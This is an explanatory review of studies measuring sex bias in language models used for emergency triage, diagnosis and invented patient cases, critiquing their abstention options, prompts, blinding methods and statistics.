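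*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) measured this effect directly outside medicine. It covers six "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer so that other software can act on the most likely one. Always taking the top answer is equivalent to a temperature near 0. One of the models, Cloudflare's clef-flash, had to guess who wrote a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender. On average it put the probability of "girl" rather than "boy" at 59%, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named one or the other.

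### What happens when a model may abstain

Letting the models abstain changed the Oxford results more than any other setting did. GPT-4o mini, which leaned most strongly toward one sex when forced to choose, abstained every time. Claude and Gemini abstained in more than 80% of answers and DeepSeek in 58%. Changing the temperature moved these rates by at most two percentage points. Abstaining was the right answer because the vignettes contained no sign of the patient's sex.

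The guesses the models still made when they could abstain do not follow a common pattern. At temperature 0.5, Claude's were 75% female, up from 59% when it could not abstain. DeepSeek's fell from 61% female to 52%, and Gemini's lean towards men disappeared. These shares are based on very few cases. Claude's remaining guesses amount to about eight vignettes' worth of answers, roughly six female and two male, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time.

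Larger experiments outside medicine suggest that when models can abstain, the answers they still give are often biased. Havinga used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people. In some of these questions, the text doesn't show which person is the answer, so "unknown" is correct. On the ambiguous questions about gender, the five openly available decision models named a person in 8% to 61% of cases, and 59% to 81% of those answers fitted the stereotype. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) also found that general language models often used a neutral option when they had one, but their other answers were still heavily skewed.

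A deployer can also impose abstention from outside the model by acting only on answers above a chosen confidence level. Havinga tested this on IBM's granite-switch. Of its 347 answers that named a person, 212 passed the threshold, and the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85%. Stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180, but other answers fell proportionally more, from about 83 to 32, so the ratio of stereotyped to other answers rose from about 3 to nearly 6. If the same happened in a triage service, the flip rate would improve but the directional ratio would get worse.

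Measured bias can fall simply because the model has stopped answering. *SPAGBias* (2026), a test of how models associate places with gender, concludes that its "neither" option hid preferences that a two-way choice revealed. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), one Mistral model's bias score on BBQ fell from 16.4% to 1.4% when the model could answer in its own words. Most of the reduction across models came from refusals, and the paper cautions that the lower scores do not prove that the underlying bias is smaller.

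A model that abstains may not lack the information to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that had a definite answer. Three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. When the team replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that almost as often. With the extra option removed, they correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had left unanswered, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the temperature between 0 and 2 also made little difference, moving the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points.

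"Male or female?" has the same two-answer form, so some of the abstentions in the Oxford study may be a reaction to the extra option. If so, abstention would be a poor guide to what information the model has about a patient, though the abstentions could still be correct. The models in Ling and colleagues' experiment chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer.

The effect also depends on the type of question. On four-option medical exam questions, all of which included a correct answer, Ling and colleagues' models chose the added "Unknown" in only 0.6% to 2.5% of answers and lost at most three points of accuracy. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested medical multiple-choice questions under uncertainty and found that an explicit option to abstain consistently led to safer abstention. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little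 improvement, and even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. A hospital that wants its model to express uncertainty therefore has good reason to include an option to abstain, but it can't rely on the model to choose that option whenever it should.

The Oxford team did not test how abstention affects sex bias in diagnosis. They conclude that abstention reduces explicit labelling but leaves the differences in diagnosis in place. Their design could not have shown an effect on diagnosis, because the model could abstain only in the experiment on guessing the patient's sex. In the diagnosis experiment, it was told the sex and had to give five diagnoses.

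A skewed guess about a patient's sex also may not lead to a skewed diagnosis. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared questions that present two groups side by side (should a school hire Mary or James?) with questions about one person at a time (should it hire Mary?). When the text gave too little information to decide, models showed far stronger preferences in the side-by-side version. On three of their five main benchmarks, the gap between the sexes in the one-person version rarely exceeded 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking a model to choose "male" or "female" for a neutral case is a side-by-side question, whereas a triage app judges one patient at a time.

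A direct test would add "cannot judge from this information" to the permitted answers for a triage or diagnosis task, swap the patient's sex, and count the abstentions separately for each sex. If the model abstained more often for women, more women would go to a nurse for review, which could protect them or delay their care, depending on how quickly the nurse saw them.

### Disease prevalence and the study's other limits

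Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real sex differences in prevalence are too small to explain how often the models answered "female". Depression and generalised anxiety disorder are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so 60% to 67% of patients are women, yet the models labelled psychiatric cases female almost every time. A system that followed real prevalence, they argue, would give varied answers. They also point out that language models don't calculate from population statistics but learn from textbooks and teaching cases, which present anxious and depressed patients as women more often than the real numbers justify.

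The second point is plausible, but the first is weaker evidence than it seems. If 60% of patients with a condition are women, someone who must name one sex for each case will be right most often by always answering "female". Temperatures below 1.0 also make a model give its more likely answer more often. By the odds rule, a model whose probabilities matched the true 60% to 67% would answer "female" 69% to 80% of the time at 0.5, the temperature for which the study breaks its results down by specialty. At 0.2, it would do so 88% to 97% of the time. Only near-constant answers at temperature 1.0 would be hard to reconcile with real prevalence, and those would come from a handful of psychiatric vignettes.

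Either way, the model should not fill in a missing sex field in a patient's record by guessing, because the guess can mislead the next clinician who reads it. Women's share of depression cases does not establish whether a particular patient is a woman.

The team itself lists further limitations. The study treated sex as binary, did not vary age, ethnicity or other illnesses, and tested only a narrow range of temperatures. The vignettes were in English and tidier than real notes. The study did not measure whether the models' answers changed what clinicians did or what happened to patients. The models' developers do not disclose their training data and can change the models. All four models are now well behind the current ones.

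### Prompts that ask for an invented patient

In another kind of experiment, researchers name a disease and ask the model to write a case about a patient who has it. Teachers might use such cases in class, and developers might use them to train or test other systems. In 2024, Zack, Lehman and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way with ten prompts, each worded differently. According to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), 97% of its patients with rheumatoid arthritis were women. The disease is more common in women, but GPT-4 left out men almost entirely.

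The problem persists in newer models that reason before they answer. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For each of 18 conditions, they ran ten prompts 100 times each on both models, producing 36,000 vignettes. The median difference (the share of women in the vignettes minus their share among US patients) was −27 percentage points for o3-mini and −23 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models over-represented the sex that is more common among real patients.

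The share of women was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 12 each for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 relies on Zack and colleagues' published figures. Only the newer prompts specified a US population, which, if anything, should have helped the newer models.

Docking and colleagues also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, the text it writes before its answer. The model often noted that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a patient from that group, without citing any numbers. The researchers suggest that reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by making these associations explicit. Twenty traces are too few to establish that, and the two reasoning models did no worse than GPT-4 on sex bias.

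A simpler explanation for part of the exaggeration is that each request is separate, so the model has no record of the patients it has already written. If it writes the most typical patient every time, all its cases of a disease can be female when only 60% of real patients are, even though no single case is wrong. To fix this, Docking and colleagues propose telling the model to follow real disease statistics or showing it the cases it has already written, but they tested neither. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) put the first kind of instruction in the system message, but its analysis covers race, not sex.

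In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, a French team (Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues, 2025) tested a change of prompt. They further trained seven openly available models on 2,048 real French cases, then had them write 21,000 new cases about ten conditions. A third of the prompts described a man, a third described a woman, and a third left the gender out.

When the prompt didn't specify the patient's sex, 64% of the patients were men and 34% were women, although the training cases were almost evenly split. For heart attack, the models wrote about eight men for every woman, while the real ratio in France is about three to two. For depression, they wrote 1.8 men for every woman, although women are about two-thirds of real patients. Outside breast and ovarian cancer, these models mostly defaulted to men, whereas o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had exaggerated the real majority.

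The team set the temperature to 1 to avoid sharpening the models' preferences. However, it also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most likely next words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 90%. If a model gives "man" a probability of at least 90%, this setting removes "woman" from the options. Some of the imbalance may therefore come from the top-p setting.

Stating the gender in the prompt worked much better than leaving it to the model. About 88% of cases matched the requested gender, for both women and men, and Ducel and colleagues recommend this strategy as the fairest. It lets the person requesting the cases decide how many should be about women. That person still has to choose between equal numbers and real prevalence. Ducel and colleagues object to both options because equal numbers make no sense for prostate cancer and prevalence figures reflect doctors'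 missed diagnoses.

The remaining 12% of cases contradicted the stated gender or mixed the two. The detection software was 98% accurate, so misclassification can explain only a small part of these failures. They were most common when the requested gender was unexpected for the disease. For breast cancer, the models overrode the prompt in 24% of cases, nearly always by turning a man into a woman. The models were small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and a current commercial model may follow instructions more closely. A service that passes the patient's sex to a model can check for the same error by comparing the sex in each output with the sex in the record.

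## Emergency-record experiments that reword the prompt or remove the patient's sex

Tsintsiper and colleagues changed one line of their instructions and tested the change on 50 cases. In May 2026, Young and Matthews tested four prompts on 9,346 counterfactual pairs, enough to measure both the direction and size of an effect. They built the pairs from visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Five models rated every version under every prompt at temperature 0, which produced 374,275 ratings on the five-level urgency scale.

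The hospital's research database contains no names, so each patient got an invented first name typical of their sex and race. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, becomes DeShawn, a man with the same age, complaint, vital signs, pain score and medications.

The baseline prompt opens with "You are an experienced emergency department triage nurse" and calls for a triage level and a brief justification. The chain-of-thought prompt adds "Think through your reasoning step by step" and lists four steps: the complaint, the vital signs, the resources the patient will need, and the level. The fairness prompt contains an instruction to use only signs of clinical severity, followed by "Do NOT let patient demographics (age, gender, race, name) influence your clinical judgment."

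Blinding keeps the baseline prompt but deletes the line in the patient's record that gives the name, age and sex, and changes any remaining pronouns in the record to "they" or "their".

In the table, agreement means quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the model's ratings with those the hospital's staff gave at the time. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The net gap is the share of pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent rating minus the share in which the man does. It equals flip rate × (ratio − 1) ÷ (ratio + 1).

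| Model | Prompt | Agreement | Flip rate | Directional ratio (95% interval) | Net gap against women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Baseline | 0.598 | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 0.006 | 11.6% | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) | 0.0 |
| | Fairness | 0.601 | 11.7% | 1.10 (0.97–1.24) | 0.6 |
| | Blinded | 0.584 | 0.5% | 1.22 (0.71–2.20) | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Baseline | 0.436 | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 |
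| | Chain-of-thought | −0.017 | 63.9% | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | −3.4 |
| | Fairness | 0.372 | 48.9% | 0.96 (0.91–1.02) | −1.0 |
| | Blinded | 0.208 | 63.5% | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Baseline | 0.535 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 0.359 | 57.5% | 1.35 (1.28–1.43) | 8.6 |
| | Fairness | 0.510 | 11.3% | 2.12 (1.87–2.42) | 4.1 |
| | Blinded | 0.446 | 11.9% | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) | 0.0 |
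| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Baseline | 0.496 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 0.366 | 46.9% | 1.04 (0.98–1.11) | 0.9 |
| | Fairness | 0.431 | 34.3% | 1.05 (0.98–1.12) | 0.8 |
| | Blinded | 0.456 | 13.5% | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | Baseline | 0.458 | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 0.268 | 46.9% | 0.86 (0.81–0.91) | −3.5 |
| | Fairness | 0.417 | 38.1% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) | −4.2 |
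| | Blinded | 0.417 | 4.8% | 0.99 (0.82–1.18) | 0.0 |

DeepSeek has the clearest bias under the baseline prompt. Its flip rate is 12.0%, or about 1,121 pairs. The ratio of 2.15 means that the woman got the less urgent rating in about 765 of these and the man in about 356. The difference is 409 pairs, or 4.4 in every 100 of all pairs, which would almost never happen by chance if neither sex were favoured.

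The net gap is useful because run-to-run noise distorts the flip rate and the ratio. If a new prompt made DeepSeek more erratic and added 1,000 random flips, 500 in each direction, the flip rate would nearly double and the ratio would fall from 2.15 to 1.48, making the bias look smaller. The net gap would still be 409 pairs.

DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8, compared with 1.34 overall. For psychiatric complaints, where Young and Matthews had also expected a large effect, the two models' ratios were only 1.45 and 1.20. Gemini's ratio rose with age, from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those 65 and over. Hospitals have recorded the reverse pattern after heart attacks, with younger women faring worst relative to men of the same age.

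A hospital that relied on only two routine checks would have passed DeepSeek, the model with the strongest bias against women. DeepSeek gave the two most urgent levels to women and men at rates only 2.4 percentage points apart. Among patients at the same level, the share who later needed a hospital bed differed between the sexes by at most 1.3 points. Both differences were within the limits that Young and Matthews had set in advance.

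### The blinded pairs are identical texts

Blinding the models to the patient's sex seems to have had very different effects. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 4.8%. DeepSeek's and Mistral's hardly changed, and Nemotron's rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Young and Matthews conclude that the value of blinding depends on the model.

However, the two blinded records in a pair are identical, because the swap from Keisha to DeShawn changed only the name, the sex and any pronouns, and blinding removes all three. The paper's appendix shows a single blinded record for this pair. A flip between blinded versions therefore means that the model gave different ratings in two runs on the same input, which Nemotron did 63.5% of the time.

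The ratios support this reading. Random flips should go against women and men equally often, and in the blinded runs every model's 95% interval for the ratio includes 1. The Gemini results provide another check, because Young and Matthews sent that model 500 vignettes twice without changing anything. Two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) got different ratings, close to the 0.5% for Gemini's blinded pairs.

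They rightly conclude that Gemini's remaining flips are noise, but they don't conclude this for the other four models and leave a test-retest of those models to future work. The blinded runs already amount to such a test, with 9,346 repeats per model on the same provider as the main experiment.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron exceed the study's 5% allowance for chance even on identical inputs, so their baseline flip rates alone can't show that the patient's sex affects the rating. Gemini's baseline flip rate is far above its rate on identical inputs, and GPT-4.1-Nano's is about double. For DeepSeek, the evidence of bias is the difference between 765 and 356, not its 12.0% baseline flip rate. Mistral shows no effect of sex under the baseline prompt beyond what chance could explain.

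Removing the patient's age may make more cases borderline, so noise could be lower on the full record than on the blinded one. When Young and Matthews replaced each name with another typical of the same sex and race, 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings changed, about equally in both directions. By this rough check, DeepSeek's noise on full records is probably no more than about 10%.

Rounding errors at temperature 0 are unlikely to account for a rate like Nemotron's. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models five times each on 352 children's emergency records, with random sampling turned off. Seven models gave identical ratings every time. A small version of Google's MedGemma was consistent on only 3.7% of the records, and the team dropped it from the bias tests because they couldn't have told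 bias from noise. Nemotron would not have qualified by that standard either. Its provider may not have applied the temperature setting, or the software that extracted its ratings may have misread some answers.

Blinding makes the two versions identical, so it necessarily removes any effect of the name and sex labels. It also reduced agreement with the hospital's ratings by 0.014 for Gemini, about 0.04 for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, 0.089 for DeepSeek and 0.228 for Nemotron. Young and Matthews had set 0.05 as the largest acceptable loss, which Nemotron and DeepSeek, the model that most needed blinding, both exceeded. Some of the loss may have occurred because the blinding also deleted the patient's age, which a triage nurse would want to know.

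### Telling the model to be fair

The fairness prompt worked best on Gemini. The ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, slightly more than chance would easily explain, and agreement did not fall. Flips also became more balanced between the sexes, with the excess against women falling from about 160 pairs to about 50. But the flip rate stayed at 11.7%, so about one patient in nine would still have got a different rating as the other sex. Gemini has so little noise that nearly all of these flips are real responses to the new name and sex.

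On DeepSeek, the instruction did almost nothing: the ratio went from 2.15 to 2.12.

This prompt raised the flip rate on both models that OpenRouter served, from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that naming age, gender and race draws the model's attention to them. This could be true, but Mistral's extra flips are almost evenly split, as they would be if the longer prompt had simply made the model erratic. Nobody sent Mistral the same record twice with this prompt, so the two explanations can't be told apart.

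In GPT-4.1-Nano, however, the instruction to treat everyone alike appears to have created a bias against men. The model's ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.80, and its net gap went from 0.5 points against women, which could be chance, to 4.2 points against men. That is nearly as large as DeepSeek's bias against women under the baseline prompt. A hospital that added such an instruction to its system message without testing it could introduce a similar bias.

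Models don't always follow instructions, even when the instructions are more detailed. Aljohani and colleagues gave every model a prompt that listed the things it must ignore, including race, language, insurance, housing and how crowded the department was. They then added one such fact at a time to a child's record, but did not vary sex. The rating changed in 16% of cases for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and in about 41% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and for the largest general version of MedGemma. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained further on triage records changed only 5% of its ratings, but still responded strongly to real danger signs such as a seizure.

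These figures overstate the bias, because some of the change comes from adding a line of any kind. Qwen2.5-7B changed 19% of its ratings when the extra line said that the family spoke English, and 26% when the line said that they needed an interpreter. Every run used the list of forbidden factors, so the experiment can't show whether the list helped.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The chain-of-thought prompt lowered agreement with the hospital's ratings in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. Gemini's flip rate held steady only because it rated 93% of patients level 1, the level for people who need resuscitation, which made its ratings useless. Under the baseline prompt, it rated 1.6% of patients level 1.

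Young and Matthews think the models treated each risk they listed as a reason for more urgency. Another possible explanation is that software misread answers that were cut off. The study capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and a long chain of reasoning can reach the cap before it gets to the rating. If the software searched a cut-off answer for any digit from 1 to 5, it might have taken the "1" at the start of the first step as the rating. Only five answers in the whole study failed to yield a rating, which would be surprising if many were cut off and the software accepted ratings only from a proper final line. Reading a few dozen of Gemini's raw answers would settle the question.

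If the ratings are sound, DeepSeek's result is the most worrying in the table. Its net gap nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though its directional ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, which would look like progress if reported alone. The lower ratio reflects about 3,090 pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating and about 2,290 in which the man did.

### A change of serving provider

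Young and Matthews also tested whether the name or the sex label caused the flips. They tried three further edits with Gemini and DeepSeek. One changed only the sex label and pronouns. Another changed only the name, to one typical of the same sex and race. The last removed the name and sex but kept the age.

| Edit | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
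| Name and sex changed (main experiment) | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Sex only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and sex removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

Oddly, changing only the patient's sex or only the name flipped more of Gemini's ratings than changing both, and giving a woman another woman's name had about as much effect as changing her sex. Young and Matthews suggest that Gemini's ratings are more stable when the name matches the sex, and that its bias against women emerges only from the combination of sex and name.

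A change of provider could be a simpler explanation for Gemini's high flip rates. Gemini ran on Ollama Cloud in the main experiment but on OpenRouter for the three extra edits. The study compares the model's rating of each edited record with its rating of the original. The extra runs produced 28,038 ratings per model, three for each of the 9,346 pairs, so Gemini apparently did not rate the originals again on OpenRouter. Every flip in its last three rows would then be a difference between a rating from one provider and a rating from the other. If Gemini behaves differently on the two services, all three edits would show high flip rates regardless of what they changed, which is consistent with the observed rates of 18% to 19%.

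Young and Matthews mention the switch as a limitation, but they base their account of Gemini on these rows. They could check it with data they already have, because the 500 vignettes in the test-retest have ratings from both providers.

Two providers could plausibly get different answers from the same model. For example, the study's list of settings (temperature, answer length, retries) does not include Gemini's thinking level, so each provider may have applied its own default. If the provider does explain the pattern, switching Gemini's provider changed more ratings than changing the patient's name and sex did. A hospital might switch providers to save money without considering it a clinical change.

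DeepSeek ran on Ollama Cloud throughout, so the results in its column are easier to trust. It shows a clear bias with the sex label alone, none with the name alone, and the most with both. Deleting names from the record but leaving "female" in it would therefore not remove this model's bias.

Young and Matthews mistakenly infer from the last row that age carries the remaining bias. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 with the age kept and 1.00 with the age removed as well, but these figures come from different comparisons. The 1.00 comes from comparing two identical blinded records. The 1.25 comes from comparing a record without name and sex against the original, which still has both, so it includes the bias in the originals. Had they compared two records that both kept the age but not the name or sex, those would also have been identical, and the ratio would have been 1, apart from noise.

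A hospital could therefore remove the name and sex and keep the age without reintroducing this bias. The hospital would need to know how well DeepSeek agrees with nurses on records in that form, but the study reports only the flips.

### A model trained to copy nurses

The five models above learned about triage from general text. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model to reproduce the decisions of nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital. They used records of 144,888 adult visits, training Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters, on half of them and having a second model rewrite the other half with the patient's sex reversed. Two reviewers checked 500 of the rewritten notes and found no changes to the clinical content.

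The trained model gave different ratings to the two versions in 8.4% of the pairs. It rated the woman's version as less urgent about 1.1 percentage points more often than the man's. When the team repeated the experiment with records from the same Boston hospital that Young and Matthews used, the ratings differed in 28.2% of the pairs and the gap was 2.2 percentage points.

These are net gaps, so they can be compared with those in the first table. The gap is 1.1 for the Bordeaux model and 2.2 for the Boston model, compared with 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini. Young and Matthews describe their effects as substantially larger than the French team's, but they were comparing a ratio with a percentage. As directional ratios, the French team's results are roughly 1.3 in Bordeaux and 1.2 in Boston, close to Gemini's 1.34.

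The average difference in Bordeaux is about a hundredth of a level on a five-level scale. Guerra-Adames and colleagues aimed to use the model to study the nurses' recorded decisions, not to test a product. They say that only clinicians re-rating the same notes without knowing the patient's sex could show whether the gap matters for patient care. The gap was concentrated in records from female nurses, and the input included the nurse's sex. This suggests the model had learned something from the records, although the sample for male nurses was much smaller.

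The most useful result for deployers comes from records with conflicting information about the patient's sex, which appeared in both a data field and the nurse's notes. When the team changed only the notes, 18.7% of ratings changed. When they changed only the field, 31.9% did, nearly four times the rate for a complete, consistent swap. The direction was largely the same for women and men: changing only the notes made ratings more urgent, and changing only the field made them less urgent. The team interprets this as two channels of sex information pulling in opposite directions. It looks more like a reaction to the mismatch, since the model had rarely seen a record with "male" in the field and "she" in the notes. An app that adds the sex from a patient's account to her message can create such a mismatch when the account is wrong. A blinding tool that removes the patient's sex from the field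 but misses it in the notes creates a different kind of inconsistency.

The team also removed every mention of sex from the Boston records and trained a new model on the neutral versions. The original model had rated men more urgent than women by an average of 0.033 of a level. In the new model the difference was 0.0005, too small to distinguish from zero. The new model agreed with the nurses at least as well as the original did (0.627 compared with 0.603).

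This is better evidence for blinding than the paired results from the same hospital, because it compares real women with real men and the team removed only the references to sex. However, it covers one model and one training run, and the team retrained the model. A hospital that rents a commercial model can remove sex from the input, but the model will still have learned from text that mentions it.

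### A test in which women came out as more urgent

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a small public sample of the same Boston records. They gave each patient 12 identities, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and had seven models rate all 2,280 resulting cases at temperature 0.

Under a plain prompt, three models gave women significantly more urgent ratings than men. The gap was 0.11 of a level in GPT-4o mini, 0.16 in Claude 3 Haiku and 0.27 in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude 3 Sonnet gap is more than twenty times the Bordeaux figure and in the opposite direction. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex. The gaps also depended on race. For example, GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women at 2.38 on average and White men at 3.05.

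Lee and colleagues can't explain the direction of the bias, but they suspect that safety training may have overcorrected. The study had fewer than 200 patients, so its estimates of the size of the bias are rough. Still, it suggests that language models don't simply inherit medicine's habit of taking women less seriously. Some models do show that bias, but others show the opposite, and a hospital can't tell which kind it has without testing it.

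In Lee and colleagues' study, step-by-step prompting eliminated the gap in GPT-4o mini, reduced it to 0.03 in Claude 3 Sonnet, where it was no longer significant, and halved it in Claude 3 Haiku. These results may differ from those of the larger Boston study because the prompt also contained detailed triage guidelines. Another possible reason is that Lee and colleagues compare average ratings, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

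They also warn that removing the patient's sex is not a simple fix, because it is sometimes clinically relevant. The larger Boston study can't measure the effect of losing that information, because its pairs leave out pregnancy and the reproductive organs, where the patient's sex matters most.

### Clues that remain after blinding

A record can still reveal that a patient is a woman after the word "female" is removed. Her medication list may include a contraceptive pill, for example. Counterfactual pairs can't detect bias caused by such clues, because both versions keep the same list. If a model rated everyone on the pill as less urgent, the female and male versions would get the same lower rating, and comparing them would miss the bias against real women. Detecting it requires comparing real women's blinded records with real men's. The French team did this with its retrained model and found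 no average gap.

The prompt in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) still states the patient's gender, race and age. The experiment therefore did not test whether clues in the text can bring bias back once explicit labels are removed, although Young and Matthews cite it as proof that they can.

Zhang added one sentence about the patient's circumstances, such as insurance, housing or a recent stay in jail, to 220 emergency records and asked GPT-4o mini for a rating. The sentences covered 32 topics, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three-quarters of the topics, the two versions led to significantly different average ratings. For some, both versions moved the rating in the same direction, as if mentioning the topic were enough to shift it. One sentence describes a patient who drove in "after recognizing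 his symptoms promptly". Zhang added it to women's records too, so a few of the shifts may come from a contradiction like the ones in Bordeaux.

The result is only indirectly relevant to blinding. Zhang found that the model treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and that White patients arrive by ambulance more often than equally ill Black patients. Any circumstance that differs between women and men could produce a sex gap in the same way, even if the record never mentions sex. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

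*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested removing the patient's sex from patients' own messages, which are closer to what the woman typing into her hospital's app would send. The team used questions from invented cancer patients and posts from a Reddit medical forum, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. Four models answered each message three times at temperature 0.7, and the team recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. Unlike the Boston studies, this one corrected for noise throughout, counting only changes beyond those that appeared when the team resent the original message.

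Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about managing at home 7.8 percentage points more often than noise did, and removing the gender changed it 7.4 points more often. Advice to see a clinician changed less, exceeding noise by 1.7 points when gender was swapped and 2.7 points when it was removed. Removing gender also tended to reduce care, as the share of patients newly told to look after themselves rose by 3.1 points.

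But sex may have little to do with it, because the models seem to react to almost any edit. Adding stray spaces to the message changed the home-care advice by 6.4 points, and putting the message in capitals changed it by 5.4. Also, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, made the edits that removed gender, and it may have changed more than gender.

The team also asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the neutral text. The best model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so these messages held few clues that the models could use. Advice still differed between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. GPT-4, for instance, did not advise urgent care for any of the cancer patients it guessed were women. Gourabathina and colleagues regard the difference as a sign of bias, but the two groups may have had different illnesses.

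In a separate test on 1,333 exam-style cases, removing the patient's gender lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 8.5 points, and inserting stray spaces lowered it by 8.7. A hospital that wants to blind its records can avoid some of this risk by not sending the sex field, instead of having another model rewrite the text. It would still have to handle messages in which patients state their sex, such as "I'm a 54-year-old woman".

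## Accuracy studies of prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning

In the Boston triage records, a step-by-step prompt lowered agreement with the hospital's ratings in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. A month later, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) published *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, which found no significant differences by race or sex under a step-by-step prompt. They suggest instead that such prompts may reduce bias. Hospitals can add "think step by step" to a prompt at almost no cost, so they need to know which result to trust.

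### The radiology study

The Osaka Metropolitan University team used 286 cases from *Diagnosis Please*, a series in the journal *Radiology*, after excluding diseases that mainly affect one sex. They wrote eight versions of each case, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They changed only the opening words, for example from "A 45-year-old Black male" to "A 45-year-old Black female".

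GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each named one diagnosis per version from the patient's history and a written description of the scan, and separately from the history and the images. With three prompts and three repeats of every request, the models produced 123,552 responses, all at temperature 1.0. Three radiologists checked each diagnosis against the published one, and the model's diagnosis counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

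The basic prompt told the model to act as a hypothetical physician and give the most probable diagnosis. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Please think step by step for the provided case." The third prompt, which the team calls self-consistency, told the model to repeat the diagnostic process ten times and reconcile the results. Self-consistency normally means collecting several separate answers and keeping the most common one. Here the model did everything in a single answer, and it may not have made ten real attempts.

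The choice of prompt did not significantly affect accuracy. GPT-5 was right about 81% of the time from written descriptions and 50% from images, while the other two models were right about 55% and 26% of the time. But the number of significant differences between patient groups fell from ten to four to none across the prompts. The last two columns of the table are averages over the study's 24 comparisons of women with men under each prompt, calculated from its published accuracies.

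| Prompt | Significant differences, race and sex (of 96) | Significant differences, sex only (of 24) | Average size of the gap between women and men | Women's accuracy minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 3 | 1.0 points | +0.1 points |
| Self-consistency | 4 | 1 | 0.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Chain-of-thought | 0 | 0 | 0.9 points | −0.4 points |

### As many significant results as chance would produce

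Horiuchi and colleagues made 216 comparisons between racial or ethnic groups and 72 between women and men, and called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05. About 5% of comparisons pass that threshold even when there is no real difference. Chance alone would therefore produce about 14 significant results across the 288 comparisons, and they found 14. In the comparisons between women and men, chance would produce 3.6, and they found four. The models were more accurate for women in three of those four.

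Researchers usually guard against chance findings by correcting for the number of comparisons. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by that number, which here gives 0.00017. The smallest p-value in the study was about 0.02, so no result would have remained significant. Lee and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction in their triage study, and Krieger and colleagues used a milder one in their study of heart patients, so the significant results in both studies are harder to attribute to chance.

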